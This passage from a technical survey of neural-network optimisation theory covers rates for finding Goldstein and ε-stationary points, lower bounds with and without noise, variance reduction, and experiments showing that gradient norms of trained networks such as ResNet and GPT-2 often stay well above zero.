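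With noisy gradients, Zhang and colleagues needed order δ⁻¹ε⁻⁴ queries. Cutkosky, Mehta and Orabona (2023), in *Optimal, Stochastic, Non-smooth, Non-convex Optimization through Online-to-Non-convex Conversion*, reduced this to δ⁻¹ε⁻³ and proved that this order is optimal when ε is at most of order δ. They also evaluate each gradient at a random point on the segment between two iterates, so that on average its inner product with the step equals the change in loss, with no curvature term.

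The method groups the steps into blocks of T and limits each step to length δ/T, so no block spans more than δ. An online learning algorithm chooses each step before it receives the next gradient, and does almost as well as the best fixed step in hindsight. If the average gradient in a block has norm above ε, the best fixed step would lower the loss by at least δε over the block, and the online algorithm falls short of that decrease by at most about δG/√T. With blocks of order G²/ε² steps, this shortfall is small enough that at most about Δ/(δε) blocks can pass before one has a small average gradient. This again gives the total of ΔG²/(δε³).

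Familiar optimisers can reach this rate with little change. Zhang and Cutkosky obtained it for stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum by multiplying each update by an exponentially distributed random number (*Random Scaling and Momentum for Non-smooth Non-convex Optimization*). Ahn, Magakyan and Cutkosky proved it for schedule-free SGD (*General framework for online-to-nonconvex conversion*).

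### Why randomness matters

For smooth losses, plain gradient descent matches the best randomised methods in high dimension up to a constant factor, but this changes when the loss has corners. Jordan, Kornowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deterministic Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization*, proved that a deterministic method may need at least n − 1 queries to find a Goldstein point in n dimensions, even for fixed tolerances such as ε = G/253. With 101,000 weights, the first 100,998 queries can all fail to find such a point.

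The proof again uses a resisting oracle, which answers every query with value 0 and slope 1 along the first axis. It then picks a direction v orthogonal to all the queries. The function matches the oracle's answers in a tiny neighbourhood of each query and elsewhere mostly follows max(v·x, −1), which falls steadily along −v until it levels off. A method that receives gradients but no function values cannot guarantee a Goldstein point in any finite number of queries.

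Even slight smoothness removes the obstacle. For a loss with smoothness constant β, Jordan and colleagues replaced the random point by a binary search and obtained a deterministic count of order

ΔG² log(βGδ/ε)/(δε³).

If β is exponential in depth, it contributes only a factor proportional to the depth here. But G may also be exponential in depth. Moreover, a Goldstein point is guaranteed to have a small gradient at the point itself only when δ is about ε/(3β), and this choice of δ reintroduces the full factor of β.

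Another approach first smooths the loss, for example by averaging it over small random shifts of the weights. The resulting smoothness constant grows like √n, where n is the number of weights; for 101,000 weights, √n is about 318. Kornowski and Shamir proved, under mild assumptions, that no efficient method that only queries the function can improve on this growth by more than logarithmic factors.

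### ReLU networks and smooth activations

ReLU networks with bounded weights are among the functions that Zhang and colleagues study, so the positive results for Goldstein points apply to them. The negative results are less relevant, because nobody has shown that the hard functions arise as training losses. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, neuron j has corners only where wⱼ·xᵢ = 0 for some training input xᵢ. The data therefore fix the corners' locations before training starts, whereas the proofs place corners away from the points the algorithm has queried. Jordan and colleagues used such knowledge of a function's structure to avoid their own lower bound. Their deterministic procedure uses a ReLU network's architecture to smooth it without a penalty that grows with n, while preserving its Goldstein points.

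Smooth activations have no corners. GELU, for example, multiplies its input z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and its second derivative never exceeds 0.8 in absolute value. A GELU network therefore has a Hessian everywhere, and ordinary ε-stationarity is well defined.

Large weights can still produce bends that are almost corners. Multiplying a GELU neuron's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100 makes its output very close to that of a ReLU neuron, with a slope that changes at a rate of up to 80 near zero. So GELU ensures that β is finite on any bounded region, but it does not keep β small or the weights bounded. Its smoothness does not prevent oscillation at large step sizes either, since tanh networks are also smooth and reach the edge of stability.

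### The descent inequality with noise

A minibatch gradient g equals ∇F(w) on average over the random choice of examples. Suppose the mean squared error E‖g − ∇F(w)‖² is at most σ². Replacing the full gradient by g in the descent inequality and averaging gives

E F(w − ηg) ≤ F(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇F(w)‖² + ½βη²σ².

The last term is new. It comes from the curved part of the loss, which depends on E‖g‖², and this is at most ‖∇F(w)‖² + σ². For η up to 1/β, adding up T steps gives

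average of E‖∇F‖² ≤ 2Δ/(ηT) + βησ².

The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. To bring the total down to ε² when ε is below σ, take η = ε²/(2βσ²), which makes the second term ε²/2. The first term is then also at most ε²/2 after

T = 8βΔσ²/ε⁴

steps. For β = 100, Δ = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the step size is 5 × 10⁻⁷ and the count is 80 billion, compared with two million full-gradient steps.

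However, each minibatch step uses far fewer examples. If gradients of single examples have variance σ₁², a batch of b independently drawn examples has variance σ₁²/b, and the total number of example gradients is 8βΔσ₁²/ε⁴ for any moderate b. With full gradients, the total is 2βΔN/ε². The minibatch bound is lower when N exceeds 4σ₁²/ε², which is 40,000 examples for σ₁ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

With minibatch gradients, the guarantee is for an iterate picked at random from the run. Stopping at the first small gradient no longer works, because a minibatch gradient can be small when ∇F is not. Checking the size of ∇F requires a pass over much or all of the data.

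### The noise floor

On ½βw² one can calculate exactly where a constant step size leads. Each update multiplies w by 1 − ηβ and adds noise of variance η²σ². In the long run the shrinking and the noise balance, and the mean squared gradient settles at

ηβσ²/(2 − ηβ).

For β = 100, σ = 1 and η = 0.001, the mean squared gradient norm stays at about 0.053 however long training lasts, so the typical gradient norm is about 0.23. Reducing the typical norm to 0.01 requires a step size of about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

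The floor disappears if the gradient noise tends to zero. If each example's loss is nonnegative with smoothness constant β, its squared gradient norm is at most 2β times the loss. The noise variance is therefore at most 2βF(w), which tends to zero as the network comes to fit every example. An overparameterised network has enough parameters to do this.

Step sizes that shrink over time also remove the floor, but a single σ may not bound the gradient noise everywhere. Patel and colleagues proved that minibatch gradients have unbounded variance even for a small classifier with linear hidden neurons. They also proved that stochastic gradient descent either converges to a stationary point or diverges for a class of smooth losses that includes this classifier's loss, provided the step sizes have an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. Their theorem gives no rate, and they explain that no rate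 can hold for a class this broad.

### The best possible rates with noise

No algorithm can improve the ε⁻⁴ count without further assumptions. Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* that every algorithm needs at least order βΔσ²/ε⁴ noisy gradients in the worst case, even if it also has access to exact function values.

The lower bound starts from a chain of about βΔ/ε² links, in which each query reveals at most one new coordinate. Noise then hides the next coordinate most of the time. The reported derivative for that coordinate is zero with probability 1 − p and the true derivative divided by p with probability p, so it is correct on average. Since the true derivative has size about ε, the variance is about ε²/p, and a variance of σ² allows p to be as small as ε²/σ². For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the algorithm then makes progress about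 once in 10,000 queries. Noise therefore multiplies the number of queries by about σ²/ε², whereas for convex functions it only adds a separate term.

Reaching ε⁻³ requires two extra conditions. When the weights move by r, a minibatch's gradient must change by at most β̄r in root mean square, and the algorithm must be able to compute the same minibatch's gradient at two settings of the weights. Methods such as SPIDER then keep a running estimate of the gradient and update it after each step by adding the difference between a new minibatch's gradients at the new and old weights. When steps are short, this difference is much less noisy than either gradient.

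The order of the count follows from balancing the examples used for accurate new gradient estimates against those used in the steps between them. With steps of length ε/β̄, each step lowers the loss by about ε²/β̄, so there are about β̄Δ/ε² steps. An accurate new estimate needs σ²/ε² examples. If the method makes one every q steps, the steps in between need about q examples each to keep the accumulated error below ε. The average number of examples per step is then about q + σ²/(qε²), which is lowest at q = σ/ε. The total is of order β̄Δσ/ε³, and Arjevani and colleagues proved a matching lower bound.

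The table gives the orders with all constants set to 1:

| Assumption besides β, Δ and σ | Order of noisy gradients | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | ε⁻⁴ | 100 million |
| Lipschitz Hessian | ε^(−3.5) | 10 million |
| Same-minibatch smoothness and two queries per minibatch | ε⁻³ | 1 million |

Despite this theoretical improvement, variance reduction has had little success in training deep networks, and the next paper takes this as a sign that the theory measures the wrong quantity.

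### Gradient norms late in training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, trained ResNet-101 on the ImageNet photographs with the standard schedule, which starts at a step size of 0.1 and divides it by ten every 30 epochs. The loss levelled off in each phase, but the norm of the full gradient stayed roughly constant, at a few tenths. They then held the step size fixed for 90 epochs and found these approximate ranges:

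| Step size | Gradient norm | Gradient noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4–0.5 | 3–4 |
| 0.01 | 0.6–1.2 | 8–10 |
| 0.001 | 0.5–2 | 12–16 |

The gradient norm rose when the step size was 100 times smaller, although with constant β and σ its noise floor should have fallen by a factor of ten. Extending the run at step size 0.01 to 300 epochs did not reduce the norm.

Sampling error does not explain these values. A norm estimated from too few images is too high, but in one test the estimate had almost stopped changing by the largest sample, where it was 0.70, down from 2.68 on the smallest. Weight decay probably does not explain them either. At a stationary point of the penalised loss, a penalty coefficient of 0.0001 leaves a data gradient of norm 0.0001‖w‖, so a norm of 0.2 would require ‖w‖ = 2,000.

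The gradient norm also stayed well above zero for Transformer-XL, a language model, on WikiText-103. Zhang and colleagues describe the model as differentiable and conclude that corners are not the cause. This argument is doubtful because Transformers of that period commonly used ReLU in their feedforward layers. The gradient norm did fall to zero on CIFAR-10, where a ResNet fits nearly all the training images.

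The descent inequality suggests why smaller steps did not help on ImageNet. Once the average loss stops changing, the expected decrease and increase at each step must cancel. If r is the curvature along the step, this requires roughly

‖∇F‖² = ½ηr·E‖g‖²

on average. With full gradients g = ∇F, so r must be 2/η, as at the edge of stability. With minibatches, a smaller η lowers the gradient norm only if r and the noise stay the same, and in these experiments the noise grew. Zhang and colleagues derive a similar relation but call their argument heuristic.

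### Convergence of the distribution of weights

Zhang and colleagues propose to study the distribution of the weights over time instead of their final position. An invariant measure is a probability distribution over weights that one training update leaves unchanged. If the weights follow such a distribution, the expected loss stays constant even though every update moves the weights. For example, the safe limit on the step size for gradient descent on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂ is 2/β = 0.02. With a step size of 0.01, the weights converge to a stationary point. At 0.04, they cycle among a few points, so the running average of the loss converges while the gradient norm stays large.

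For networks with weight decay, they proved that the average change in loss per step over the first T steps is at most of order 1/√T, without assuming a smoothness constant. This is a weak conclusion because the changes add up to the difference between the first and last loss, so their average must tend to zero whenever the loss stays bounded. The theorem does not establish how low the loss gets, and the average loss need not converge.

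It also requires small initial weights. With a weight-decay coefficient of 0.0005, five layers and the other constants equal to 1, every weight matrix must start with a spectral norm below 0.08. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition may fail in practice and prove a separate version for networks with batch normalisation.

Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues (2022), in *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge*, found a similar pattern in test accuracy. They trained four VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 from different starting points with a constant step size of 0.01. The second-layer weights followed quite different paths, but test accuracy settled into the same distribution in all four runs.

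### A later test on more models

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, measured gradient norms for two optimisers, SGD with momentum and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay:

| Model and data | Gradient norm during training |
|---|---|
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Fell with both optimisers |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | Rose |
| BERT on the C4 web text | Fell with AdamW |
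| GPT-2 on the Pile text collection | Hardly fell |

The loss kept improving on ImageNet and for GPT-2. Tran and colleagues conclude that ε-stationarity may be the wrong criterion for practical training. Their language models had 110 to 124 million parameters, so the results do not show what happens in much larger models.

They also computed the inner product of each update with a gradient taken on a fresh minibatch after the update. A positive value means the loss slopes upwards in the direction of the update at the end of the step. The average was positive in almost every deep-learning experiment, although the usual proofs rely on it being negative. The loss can still fall when the value is positive, as it does on ½βw² with step sizes between 1/β and 2/β.

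The exception was GPT-2 on the Pile in its original order, where the average was negative. Shuffling the data made it positive. Multiplying updates by random numbers, as in Zhang and Cutkosky's method, made the theory more accurate. The sum of the inner products of gradients and unscaled updates then closely followed the actual change in loss, even for GPT-2.
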